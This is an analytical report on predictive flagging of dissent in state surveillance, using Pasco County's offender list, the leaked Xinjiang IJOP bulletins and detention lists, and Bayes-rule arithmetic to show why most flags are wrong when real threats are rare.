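# Predictive flagging of dissent and feedback loops in AI-enabled state surveillance

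## What predictive flagging is and why evidence from policing bears on it

Predictive flagging means marking a person, group or place for state attention because a rule or statistical model predicts future wrongdoing. Police forces use it against burglary, car theft and shootings. Some governments also use it against dissent, meaning opposition to those in power through speech, association or protest, whether legal or not. The R Street Institute's *What works in American policing part 6* reports that the US National Institute of Justice funded seven agencies to develop predictive models in 2009. Kang (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, that the Chinese defence contractor Huadi was working with IBM on national police databases that same year, under a blueprint that included the words "Consolidate Communist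 Party rule".

The case of Matthew Lott, a teenager in Pasco County, Florida, illustrates every stage of predictive flagging. Police arrested him at least six times over 2016 and 2017, usually for break-ins at empty houses and cars, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted*, a 2020 newspaper investigation. Those arrests were the data used to score him. Under the rules in the Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018), anyone with two or more arrests for certain priority offences enters a pool, and each burglary arrest in the past three years adds at least three points to their score. Every three months a computer ranks the pool, analysts review the names by hand, and about a hundred people with the highest scores go on a list of "prolific offenders". Deputies must visit each of them at least once a quarter. Lott first went on the list at 14. By 2018 he had finished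 a residential programme, earned a school-leaving certificate and taken a maintenance job at his church. Deputies still visited him that September, while he was recovering from having his tonsils out, and returned the following month. One of them told his mother that Lott was "still labeled in our system as a prolific offender".

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Pasco's list is an example of person-based prediction, which scores or lists named people by their expected future conduct. Place-based prediction, the method of commercial software such as PredPol, forecasts where offences will be recorded, to guide patrols. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) uses "predictive policing" for both. European law treats them differently, since location-based forecasts fall outside the EU's ban on predicting individual crime, according to the law firm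 CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Searching for the culprit of a past crime is a separate task, although a standard 2013 guide from the RAND Corporation classifies it as a predictive method too.

A criminal risk score is a number that ranks a person by expected future offending. Past arrests usually weigh most, but less obvious factors can also count. The Pasco sheriff's office adds weight for people who appear in five or more crime reports, even as witnesses or victims. According to an assessment posted by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a later version of the tool counted contact with the office's own deputies.

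Such a score is rarely a probability. Pasco's manual does not translate 18 points into a percentage chance of burglary, and the Pasco Sheriff's Office concedes there that a place on the list "does not guarantee that the individual will reoffend". Even a well-tested score describes a group rather than an individual. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian uses himself as an example, explaining that the system has placed him in a group that behaves a certain way on average and has no further information about what he will do.

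The threshold is the score above which the agency flags someone. In Pasco, it depends on how many people the office puts on its list. The sheriff has put the pool at roughly 1,800 people in one reporting period, according to a legal petition posted by the SPLC, so about one in eighteen, or about 100 people, were on the list. If the office had had enough deputies to visit 300 people, it could have lowered the threshold even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

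At any threshold, four outcomes are possible. In the invented example below, an agency screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom would go on to do what it fears, and flags 100.

| | Would have done it | Would not have done it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 true positives | 70 false positives |
| **Not flagged** | 20 false negatives | 880 true negatives |

A false positive is a flag on someone who would not have done what was predicted. A false negative is a failure to flag someone who goes on to do it. The base rate is the share of the screened population that belongs to the target group, here 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to it, here 30 in 100. If the agency lowers its threshold, flags 200 people and catches 40 of the 50, it misses only 10 but wrongly flags 160, and precision drops from 30 to 20 per cent.

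Such a table is hard to fill in for real people. Reporters at the Tampa Bay Times found records indicating that Lott had stayed out of trouble after the residential programme, which would make his flag in autumn 2018 a false positive, but the sheriff's office told them that he had "continued to offend". The columns also depend on what a person would have done without police attention, which nobody can observe once the police have visited.

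### Lists of rules and systems that learn

Pasco's score needed no artificial intelligence. An employee decided that a burglary arrest was worth three points and a suspicion half as much, and a computer added up the points. Many systems that vendors and newspapers call AI work this way. Mozur, Xiao and Liu (2022), in *An Invisible Cage*, reviewed Chinese procurement documents for the New York Times and found that software built on the police's own preconceptions was more common than software that looks for new threats in data. In over a hundred of the documents, the targets were people blacklisted as "key persons", including drug users, people with mental illness, petitioners and political agitators. One product, from the company Yitu, gave officers a fill-in-the-blank menu for writing their own alarms, such as a warning whenever four people with a history of protest entered the same park.

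For a learned system, engineers instead supply past records that include each case's outcome, such as whether the person offended again, and the computer adjusts the weights until its scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. It then uses the same weights to score new people. The system may pick up combinations of factors that no officer would have thought of, and the officers who act on them may be unable to explain them.

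Some systems start with written rules and are meant to use machine learning later. In 2022, police in the city of Tianjin bought software from the camera maker Hikvision that scores how likely petitioners are to travel to Beijing. Petitioners are people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. One written rule in the procurement document raises the risk level of people who have low social status or have lived through a major tragedy. The same document provides for using the data later to train machine-learning models, as Mozur and colleagues report. If that happens, the models will learn from records that the rules helped to produce.

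The distinction between rules and statistical models is secondary for most of this report. Both kinds of system need a threshold, produce false positives and false negatives, and rely on police records and then send police out to create more. Rules have the advantage that an outsider who obtains the list can object to a specific rule, as criminologists did when they saw that Pasco awarded points for arrests even where prosecutors had dropped the charges. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six state systems and include only systems with credible evidence of machine learning or other advanced statistics. That limit is sensible for a study of AI, but it would exclude Pasco's points table and probably many of the Chinese blacklists.

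### Why use evidence from democracies

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese flagging comes from procurement documents, leaks and unsecured systems. Human Rights Watch's *China police big data systems violate privacy target dissent* (2017) drew on tender documents from police bureaus, which describe platforms intended partly to track politically threatening groups and to "alert and warn" officers about their future activities. Kang used leaked emails and classified blueprints. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, describes a researcher who clicked through an unsecured police dashboard and found files on nearly every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021. Such material shows what officials wanted to buy and sometimes what happened to the people on the lists, but it seldom includes an error rate. Chinese police face little outside scrutiny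 of whether the technology works, and they may have little reason to measure this themselves.

American agencies have had a harder time keeping outsiders from examining their programs. The Tampa Bay Times used public records requests, with help from lawyers, to obtain two versions of Pasco's manual, a list of 946 people the office had targeted since 2015, logs of more than 12,500 visits, and body-camera footage. Former deputies also described their orders on the record, but some were suing the office at the time, so their accounts alone are weaker evidence than the logs and video. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general examined a database of supposedly violent offenders and found that half of the 637 people in it had at most one arrest for violent crime. Chicago's inspector general reviewed that city's list of likely shooters and victims, and RAND researchers had earlier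 used federal funding to evaluate forecasting there and in Shreveport, Louisiana. Access was still far from complete. Pasco's office refused to say when it had listed people, so the reporters could establish only a minimum for how many were minors when listed.

It is risky to apply findings from American policing to China. Chinese police can draw on far more data than a Florida sheriff, which might make their forecasts better, and they can act on a flag with far less restraint, which makes each mistake worse. The American tools that outsiders examined most closely also tended to be ones that people were already complaining about. A deeper problem is that the two kinds of government may want different things from a forecast. Noam Yuchtman, an economist whom Mozur and colleagues interviewed, thinks that where there is no real political accountability, a system that often sends officers to people's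 doors "can work pretty well" at discouraging unrest. An official who mainly wants people to stay at home might not be bothered by a high error rate that would embarrass a sheriff who had promised precision.

Sania and colleagues treat their six systems as comparable only in how agencies designed and deployed them, not in scale, purpose or impact, and they acknowledge gaps in the public record of covert systems. Similar caution seems right here. The arithmetic of errors is the same in Florida and Tianjin, and a visit generates a new record in the same way, but actual error rates and the political consequences of error may be quite different.

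Democracies also use forecasts for more than ordinary crime. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for "alleged terrorist sympathies". In September 2026, *Predictive policing stories*, by Cushing and Masnick, relayed a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who stopped drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

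### How dissent differs from ordinary crime

Serious opponents of a government are few. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses one person in ten thousand as an illustration. Pasco's analysts had an easier task than a political police force would have at that rate, since everyone in their pool already had at least two relevant arrests. A state that screens only known petitioners, as Tianjin does, is in roughly Pasco's position, but one that searches a whole population for unknown opponents has the harder task. The base rate also depends on whom the state counts as an opponent. Organisers of an uprising are rare almost everywhere, but people with a grievance against a local official may not be.

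The authority doing the flagging makes that decision. Legislatures define burglary too, but a householder and a detective can usually agree on whether something was stolen. Hikvision's police software has offered alarms for "unlawful assembly, procession, demonstration" and for threats to petition, alongside alarms for gambling and fire hazards, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2022). The Yang family, farmers in Jiangsu province whom Kang interviewed, were trying to stop officials from taking their one and a half acres. In February 2023 they took a letter to the National Public Complaints Administration in Beijing, the government's office for complaints. Two days later police seized them at their hotel and drove them home. Criminal charges the father received in 2025 put the cost of stopping the family's "abnormal petitioning" at about $37,000. A prediction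 that the Yangs would petition would have been correct. But a police force that can make petitioning an offence can make its precision look excellent by changing the definition so that false positives count as true ones.

Dissent also usually lacks a victim who will report it. Criminologists can separate incidents reported by the public from those discovered by officers who were present or looking. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) notes that a forecasting tool produces different results depending on which source it uses, such as calls for service or arrests. Even ordinary crime is reported unevenly. In a rough illustration that the Pasco Sheriff's Office gives its deputies, the public reports about 530 of every 1,000 crimes. Still, those 530 reports do not depend on where patrols were, so an analyst can check a forecast against them. A bombing or a riot will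 also produce reports. But a critical conversation in a kitchen leaves no record unless someone is listening, so data on dissent largely reflect where the state has listened.

Informers are a partial exception, because people who denounce their neighbours create records without an officer present. Kang describes residents in Xinjiang informing on one another under the region's police data platform, but an official had appointed at least one of them to collect information on everyone in her building. Informers like her extend the state's own search, so their reports are a poor substitute for those of burglary victims, who call the police about their own losses.

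### Two opposed theses

One view is that predictive flagging entrenches rulers, meaning that it lastingly reduces the chance that anyone can remove or constrain them. Sania and colleagues include among the marks of authoritarian practice "anticipatory repression", which is coercion, intimidation and harassment before any challenge has formed. An opposition cannot grow if its members are stopped before they can meet. Kang's reporting gives this view some support. In 2015, weeks after a court ruled that officials had taken the Yangs' land illegally, police used a national surveillance system to identify human rights lawyers and detained hundreds of them. Officials then told the family that the judgment would not stand. The episode is better evidence for the power of finding known opponents than of predicting new ones.

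Anastasopoulos and Lian take the opposite view, that errors limit what such systems can do and may weaken the rulers who rely on them. They accept that AI helps a state confirm a suspect's identity, but they consider forecasting disloyalty across a population a different kind of task. A low threshold for flagging people catches innocent ones, who learn that obedience does not keep them safe, while a high threshold misses real opponents. They argue that better engineering can shift this trade-off but cannot remove it, partly because frightened people hide what they think, which leaves the government with misleading data.

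The two sides disagree less about whether the flags are wrong than about who is harmed when they are. In Pasco the families were harmed, through fines and arrests. The newspaper published its findings in 2020, but the programme lasted until 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pasco County Sheriff's Office*. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument requires that wrong flags harm rulers even where no newspaper can print the list.

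## How Xinjiang's police platform turned ordinary behaviour into detentions

Nobody in Xinjiang could have published a list like Pasco's, but people there leaked several lists abroad, along with some of the accompanying orders. These documents concern the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system in Xinjiang, the region in the far north-west of China where most of the country's nearly 11 million Uyghurs live. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people with their own Turkic language. In March 2016 China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, announced a government contract for a program that would collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activities to predict terrorism. A CETC subsidiary supplied the IJOP.

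Police and other officials used the platform through a phone app. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), by Human Rights Watch, is based on a copy of that app. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app, which made it possible to reconstruct many of the forms that officers filled in. Nobody on the project had a password or connected to the servers, so they could not determine how the central system made its calculations.

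Four bulletins from June 2017 fill part of that gap. A Communist Party security command wrote them for local officials, and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published them in 2019 as part of the China Cables leak. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told the consortium that the bulletins matched every official template he had seen.

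### What the platform collected and what it flagged

Much of the data came from machines. Cameras monitored the streets, "wifi sniffers" recorded the identifying addresses of phones and computers, and some checkpoints had "data doors" that read people's phones without their knowledge as they walked through. From July 2016, drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, so the platform could compare the person at the pump with the car's registered owner. The platform also used data on electricity use and package deliveries.

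Officials also collected data during home visits. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 employees of government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit households regularly. Visitors using the app entered details such as a person's height, blood type and political affiliation, all linked to the person's national identity number. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system was collecting data on everyone in Xinjiang, whatever their ethnicity.

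The code lists 36 "person types" for special attention. A few have some connection with violence, such as relatives of people who blew themselves up. Several concern religion, including unofficial imams, people who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Many of the others describe things almost anyone might do, such as moving to another district, having more children than the rules allowed, giving up a smartphone, or seldom using the front door. Officers also had to record whether people used any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram and many virtual private networks, although using them was not a criminal offence.

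People could also come under suspicion because of their relatives. The platform sent alerts about people whose relatives had opened a new phone account or had left the country three days earlier. Aylin, a student abroad, told Human Rights Watch that an official rang her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had had her phone number. The mother panicked, hung up and later got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days after that, police detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin. The platform treated a phone registered to someone else as a warning sign, so the official's call had frightened the mother into doing something the platform flagged.

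### From an alert to a report

When a household used more electricity than the platform treated as normal, an officer received an alert with the dates and the meter reading, and went to ask why. The officer's form listed the possible answers: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The officer also recorded whether the police should investigate in depth. Alerts about a phone that had dropped off the network, or a car that someone other than its owner had refuelled, worked similarly. The instructions could be harsher at checkpoints, where the code provides for collecting information from a person, holding them for questioning or arresting them immediately.

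On paper, an officer could accept an innocent explanation and take no further action. But the app also scored officials on the tasks they completed and let superiors track their progress. The authorities were also detaining officials they considered disloyal, so performing poorly was dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities.

### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) contains the leak's only count of what happened to people after the platform flagged them in large numbers. Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform sent officials in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". By the end of that week, the outcomes were as follows:

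| Outcome | People | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

"Education and training" meant internment in a camp without trial. A manual in the same leak set the minimum stay at a year, although ICIJ notes that some former inmates described shorter stays. Officials interned or criminally detained 16,389 people, or 67 per cent of everyone flagged. Excluding the 5,508 people they could not yet detain, the share was 87 per cent.

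The English translation of the bulletin describes those 5,508 people as "temporarily unable to be detained", which suggests that their detention was expected and only delayed, rather than still under review. The difficulties the Command listed included people who had moved away, people who had died while others used their papers, and public officials and university students, who were "difficult to handle".

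The Irish Times' *China Cables* took the figures to mean that officials judged almost everyone on the list worth detaining or watching. Figures from Kashgar prefecture, which had two-thirds of the flags, support that reading. Officials there interned 11,165 people, put 1,033 under surveillance and reported 4,156 as not yet detainable. These groups add up to 16,354, the number flagged in Kashgar, so by these figures officials there had cleared nobody.

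Whether flagged people were detained depended heavily on where they lived. Hotan prefecture put about one in six of its flagged people in criminal detention, while Kashgar, with five times as many flags, put none. When camps are included, Hotan locked up roughly nine in ten and Kizilsu about a third. Differences in local practice, or in success at finding people, seem more plausible explanations than differences between the people themselves. The prefecture figures need some caution, because the four totals for flagged people add up to 24,612 instead of 24,412, and the breakdown of surveillance cases does not add up either.

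The bulletin covers a week near the height of a campaign, and the proportion of flagged people whom officials detained may have been lower before and afterwards. Adrian Zenz, a China researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, analysed a leaked list of internees from Karakax county. He reports in *The Karakax List* (2020) that 44 per cent of those with a known entry date entered the camps between April and June 2017.

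### Screening the users of a file-sharing app

Zapya is an app that lets nearby phones swap files without an internet connection. The Command's *Bulletin No. 20* (2017), dated four days after the weekly figures, stated that the target was people who had used the app to spread violent or extremist recordings. The platform counted 1,869,310 Uyghur users since July 2016, equivalent to about one in six Uyghurs in China. It picked out 40,557 of them, about 2 per cent, who also had "harmful tags", for example as unauthorised imams, associates of such imams, or people who had repeatedly closed phone accounts. Local officials had three days to check them one by one and report back.

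Using Zapya was not enough to put someone on the list for individual checks, so this bulletin does not fully support ICIJ's statement that the system had flagged hundreds of thousands of people merely for using popular apps. But the bulletin's categories give little sign of a search for terrorists. It lists 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations and 26,602 under the heading of criminal detainees. The translation leaves it unclear whether those 26,602 had been detained themselves or only knew someone who had, but either way, earlier police action accounts for about two-thirds of the list. The bulletin gives no count of people who had actually shared a violent recording, which was supposed to be the reason for the search.

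### The Aksu and Karakax lists

The best evidence of why officials detained particular people is two leaked lists. Radio Free Asia obtained one of them, a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees", from an anonymous source. It has over 2,000 names from one part of Aksu prefecture, with detention dates from mid-2016 to late 2018. Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes the recorded reasons, which are usually a sentence or two each. Officials detained one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. Officials detained another woman for travelling to Kashgar once and staying overnight in Hotan once, both in 2013, and a man for not paying the rent on his land.

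Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the people on the Aksu List, without alleging that any of them had committed or plotted violence. About four in five of that group were listed because of a relative. The list appears to be genuine. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 immediate family members on it, and two experts on Xinjiang who saw the whole file judged it authentic.

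The Aksu List shows which grounds officials considered sufficient for detention. It leaves out people whom the platform flagged but officials let go, so it cannot show what share of flags led to detention. Like Pasco's list, it also cannot show how many flags were correct.

The Karakax List is a 137-page document about 311 people from one county in Hotan. Its bias is different, because all of them had been in a camp and had relatives who had gone abroad and not returned. Officials compiled notes on each person's family, neighbours and religious upbringing to decide whether to release that person. Zenz checked that the document was genuine by matching the identities of 337 people in it with other records, mostly from a cache of local government files.

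Zenz found 484 internees, including relatives and neighbours, and sorted the reasons for their internment into eight categories. A person could fall into more than one. The most common reason was breaking the birth-control rules. Officials had labelled 116 people "untrustworthy", usually giving little more than the decade of their birth, and for 88 of them this was effectively the only reason. One internee had accidentally landed on a foreign website after clicking on a link. Notifications from the IJOP were only the sixth most common reason.

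That ranking probably understates the platform's role. An official following up an alert could have recorded the behaviour that triggered it, such as a journey abroad, without mentioning the alert. The Aksu List overstates the role, because it contains only the platform's cases. Neither list allows a reliable estimate of how many internments across Xinjiang began with an IJOP flag.

Nearly three-quarters of the 311 cases in the Karakax List ended in a verdict of release, although release could mean close supervision or work in an industrial park that the internee had not chosen. In one case, the only recorded reason for internment was being an "untrustworthy person" born in the 1990s, and officials noted only after the internment that this person had no extreme religious thinking.

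### Whether checking tested the flag

The Command's instructions made it difficult for people to pass a check, which weakened it as a test. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017), on people with foreign nationality or papers from Chinese embassies, ordered officials to intern those inside the country for whom suspected terrorism "cannot be ruled out", or to deport them if they had given up Chinese citizenship. The Zapya bulletin applied the same rule. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) dealt with at least 4,122 people who had each opened and closed phone accounts at least three times with the same identity card. It required reports on detention within three days, although proving that someone has no connection with terrorism would be hard even with a year to do it. The Aksu List includes a man whom officials sent to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated".

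The Command described a way out for one group, public officials. A flagged official who turned out to have broken no rules could settle the matter with their employer and write a guarantee.

An official who had worked with the platform in Xinjiang described the checks to Human Rights Watch in 2019. At first, the official said, police took people into custody if the evaluation marked them as suspicious. Districts had arrest quotas, and officers began picking up people who argued with neighbours, drank or were lazy, and accusing them of extremism. By mid-2018 the same officials rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields for the past few days, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. They had too many alerts to check properly, and everyone wanted to leave.

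This is one person's anonymous account, though the part about 2017 fits the bulletin's figures. The best reading of the evidence is that in mid-2017 officials mostly confirmed flags with little checking, and that later they filled in the forms with little checking and tended to clear people. If so, supervisors could not have judged from the reports in either period whether the alerts were any good.

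### How much was prediction

Accounts differ on how technically sophisticated the IJOP is. Mulvenon, speaking to ICIJ, called it a "cybernetic brain" that used machine learning and replaced human judgement with artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch found that much of it appeared to work by simple rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. The organisation could not establish how far the central system used more advanced methods.

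The bulletins fit the simpler description better. The Command told officials to choose among detention, internment, interrogation and surveillance according to a person's tags and their "harmful weights", with harsher treatment for groups whose members had many tags. In principle this resembles Pasco's points table. Bulletin No. 9 mentions an "adjustment of identification models", so the system may have used some statistical modelling, but everything else in the four documents could be done without it. The official purpose was still predictive, because the camps were meant for people who might become dangerous, and a broad enough rule could put almost anyone in that category.

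People also found targets without the platform. Zenz describes village work teams that entered data on households, investigated the alerts that came back, and held evening meetings to evaluate suspects. One team, in a village of 154 households, reported that the number of people in "education and training" had risen from 6 to 21 since the beginning of 2017. It credited both notifications from above and its own efforts to uncover suspects. The teams had to be fully in place by 1 March that year, and the mass internments began about a month later. Zenz takes this timing as a sign that the campaign was planned around the teams. In Yarkand county the Party secretary, Wang Yongzhi, released thousands of detainees, which suggests that a local politician could overrule the decisions to detain them.

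Quotas also affect what a score can mean. Pasco limited its list to the number of people deputies had time for. In Xinjiang, higher authorities set the quota, and according to the official Human Rights Watch interviewed, they built more centres when the existing ones were full. An officer who still has a quota to fill after arresting all the terrorists has to lower the standard for arrest. That would explain why the drunkards and the man who owed rent were detained, and a more accurate platform would not have helped them.

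Prediction in the technical sense probably explains less of the mass detention than the platform's reputation suggests. The rules determined who was suspicious, and Party leaders determined how aggressively officials should pursue suspects. The platform let officials compare nearly 1.9 million app users with lists of imams, detainees and people abroad, which they could hardly have done without it. It also gave them a file to cite, which may have made it easier to treat the result as a finding about the person.

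### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked papers "pure fabrication and fake news" in a 2019 statement that ICIJ published, and denied that detention camps existed. It said that vocational centres taught Mandarin, legal knowledge and job skills to prevent terrorism, and that trainees' personal freedom was "fully guaranteed". It also said that thousands of terrorist incidents had taken place in Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since the measures began.

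Some of the violence that the government cites was real. Rioters killed nearly 200 people in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009, most of them members of China's Han majority, and from 2013 attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. But outsiders cannot easily check the official record of incidents, and even if attacks did stop, that would be poor evidence that the platform had picked out the right people. Zenz (2019), in *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts*, estimated that the authorities had interned between 900,000 and 1.8 million people, or 7.7 to 15.4 per cent of adults in Xinjiang's Turkic and Hui minorities, though he called the estimate speculative. Internment on anything like that scale, alongside thousands of new police stations and checkpoints, might suppress violence even if officials chose the internees at random. Such mass internment would also be hard to reconcile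 with the authorities' claim to be targeting terrorists "with precision".

China's denial that people were held in the centres against their will is even harder to reconcile with the documents. The camp manual instructs staff to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes during lessons, meals and toilet breaks. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang was arbitrary and discriminatory, and might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected that assessment too.

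### The platform after the mass internments

By 2018 and 2019, according to government reports that Human Rights Watch collected, officials were also using IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose model Party members. In Turpan they used it to select politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. A flag, or the lack of one, could therefore affect a person's work and income as well as their liberty.

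The platform may also have spread. According to a procurement document from January 2020, CETC built an IJOP for nearly $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. It is unclear how the police there used it. The evidence about the original platform is older. The bulletins date from 2017, and the Karakax List had left Xinjiang by June 2019. All of this evidence is too old to show whether officers were still receiving the same alerts in 2025 and 2026, or whether newer Chinese systems built on language models had taken over part of the work.

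## Why most flags are wrong when real threats are rare

Neither Pasco's list nor the Xinjiang leaks show what share of flags were correct. Arithmetic can narrow down that share, called precision, because it depends on only three numbers: the base rate, which is the share of the population that belongs to the target group; the detection rate, which is the share of the target group that the system flags; and the false-positive rate, which is the share of everyone else that it flags.

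### The formula and a worked example

To find the precision, count the correct flags and the wrong ones, then divide the correct flags by the total. Correct flags are the base rate times the detection rate. Wrong flags are the rest of the population times the false-positive rate. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

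This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it classifies both threats and non-threats correctly 99 per cent of the time, it will flag on average 9.9 of the ten threats and 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about 0.1 per cent of the people flagged would be real threats, so a government that detained everyone on the list would lock up about a thousand people for each real threat.

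Even if the program caught all ten threats, most of its flags would still be wrong. For half to be right, it could wrongly flag only about ten people, so its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. Accuracy is a misleading measure when threats are this rare, because a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.999 per cent of the population.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, expresses the same formula using the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Multiplying the odds that someone is a threat before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the example the ratio is 99, so a flag raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The flag is very informative but still almost always wrong. For half the flags to be right, the ratio must be at least 9 when the base rate is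 10 per cent, 32 when it is 3 per cent and 99 when it is 1 per cent. At the example's base rate of 1 in 100,000, it must be about 100,000.

Existing risk scores are far below that. Pollanen calculated a ratio of 4.3 for the violence flag of COMPAS, a commercial score for criminal defendants, using data from Broward County, Florida. Police there rearrested 17.3 per cent of the defendants for violence, and 47 per cent of the high-risk flags were correct. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3 per cent, precision would drop to 12 per cent. At a base rate of ten in a million, about one flag in 23,000 would be correct.

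Many evaluations report only how well a tool ranks people, usually as the chance that it scores a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. That number does not change when reoffending becomes rarer, but precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend, falls. Pollanen estimates that a tool with a ranking score of 0.70 would have a precision of about 70 per cent if half the population reoffended and about 10 per cent if 3 per cent did. Recalibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, does not help because it leaves people in the same order.

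Some tests work even when their targets are rare. A standard DNA profile matches the wrong person about once in a trillion comparisons, so a search through a million profiles should produce almost no false matches. But a DNA match identifies a person rather than predicting what they will do. Pollanen knows of no evidence that criminal records contain even a 99-fold signal about who will be violent.

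### What moving the threshold does

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion (a 3 followed by 34 zeros). But the system counts matches on any of the 1,000 attributes, so it flags about 226 in every million innocent people by chance. An officer reading one of their files could easily think that so many matches couldn't be a coincidence.

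We can see the effect of the threshold by adding ten real threats to the million people and assuming that they match 15 attributes on average, compared with five for everyone else. These averages are invented, but the pattern would be similar with other assumptions.

| Matches needed for a flag | Threats caught, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 31,800 | 0.03% |
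| 15 | 5.3 | 226 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 78% |

The strictest threshold makes most flags correct but misses nearly nine in ten threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian think both kinds of error are politically damaging for a ruler, and call the choice between them the calibration dilemma.

Collecting more data can lead to more false flags. If the agency in this example doubled the number of attributes to 2,000 and left the threshold at 15, it would flag about 83,000 innocent people instead of 226. It could avoid this by raising the threshold as the data grew, provided the new attributes separated threats from everyone else as well as the old ones did.

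Uneven surveillance has a similar effect. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen compares two groups with the same 3 per cent base rate, scored on ten risk markers such as past arrests. Any given marker appears in 15 per cent of harmless people in the lightly policed group and 35 per cent in the heavily policed group. The same rule has a precision of 64 per cent in the first group and 11 per cent in the second. The model is simplified, and the gap narrows a little if heavy policing also leaves more markers on people who really are dangerous. Still, the result is a reason to expect especially poor precision from a list like the Zapya list in Xinjiang, where earlier police action accounted for about two-thirds of the names.

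### Data mining for terrorists

Americans argued over this arithmetic after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Defense Department's Total Information Awareness program seemed intended to search large databases for signs of terrorist planning. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 because of privacy concerns. The following year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 14 data-mining programs, planned or running, for analysing intelligence and detecting terrorists.

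In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that searching a whole population for patterns would fail to find terrorists. Banks can learn what fraud looks like from thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years and each was different. Even a search that was 99 per cent accurate would flag about 3 million of nearly 300 million Americans. Jonas and Harper did not object to following links from a known suspect. The CIA already knew of two of the September 11 hijackers, one of whom was listed in the San Diego phone book under his own name.

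Soon after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched its records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He identified 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. The list had a precision of 0.4 per cent and missed 14 of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper considered the result essentially useless, which seems a little harsh, since a person on the list was tens of thousands of times more likely to be a hijacker than a random American. Their better objection is that Asher made the list when the attackers and their methods were already known, so it is poor evidence of what he would have found before the attacks.

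Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered critics of data mining at a Senate hearing. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted that a single pass would produce mostly false positives. In his example, a 99.9 per cent accurate search for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people wrongly flags about 100 people for each terrorist it finds. But he thought it naive to assume that anyone would build a system that way. He also thought that models could learn from steps towards an attack that are more common than attacks themselves, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and attendance at training camps. This would give models more examples to learn from but do less to reduce false positives, because most identity thieves are not terrorists.

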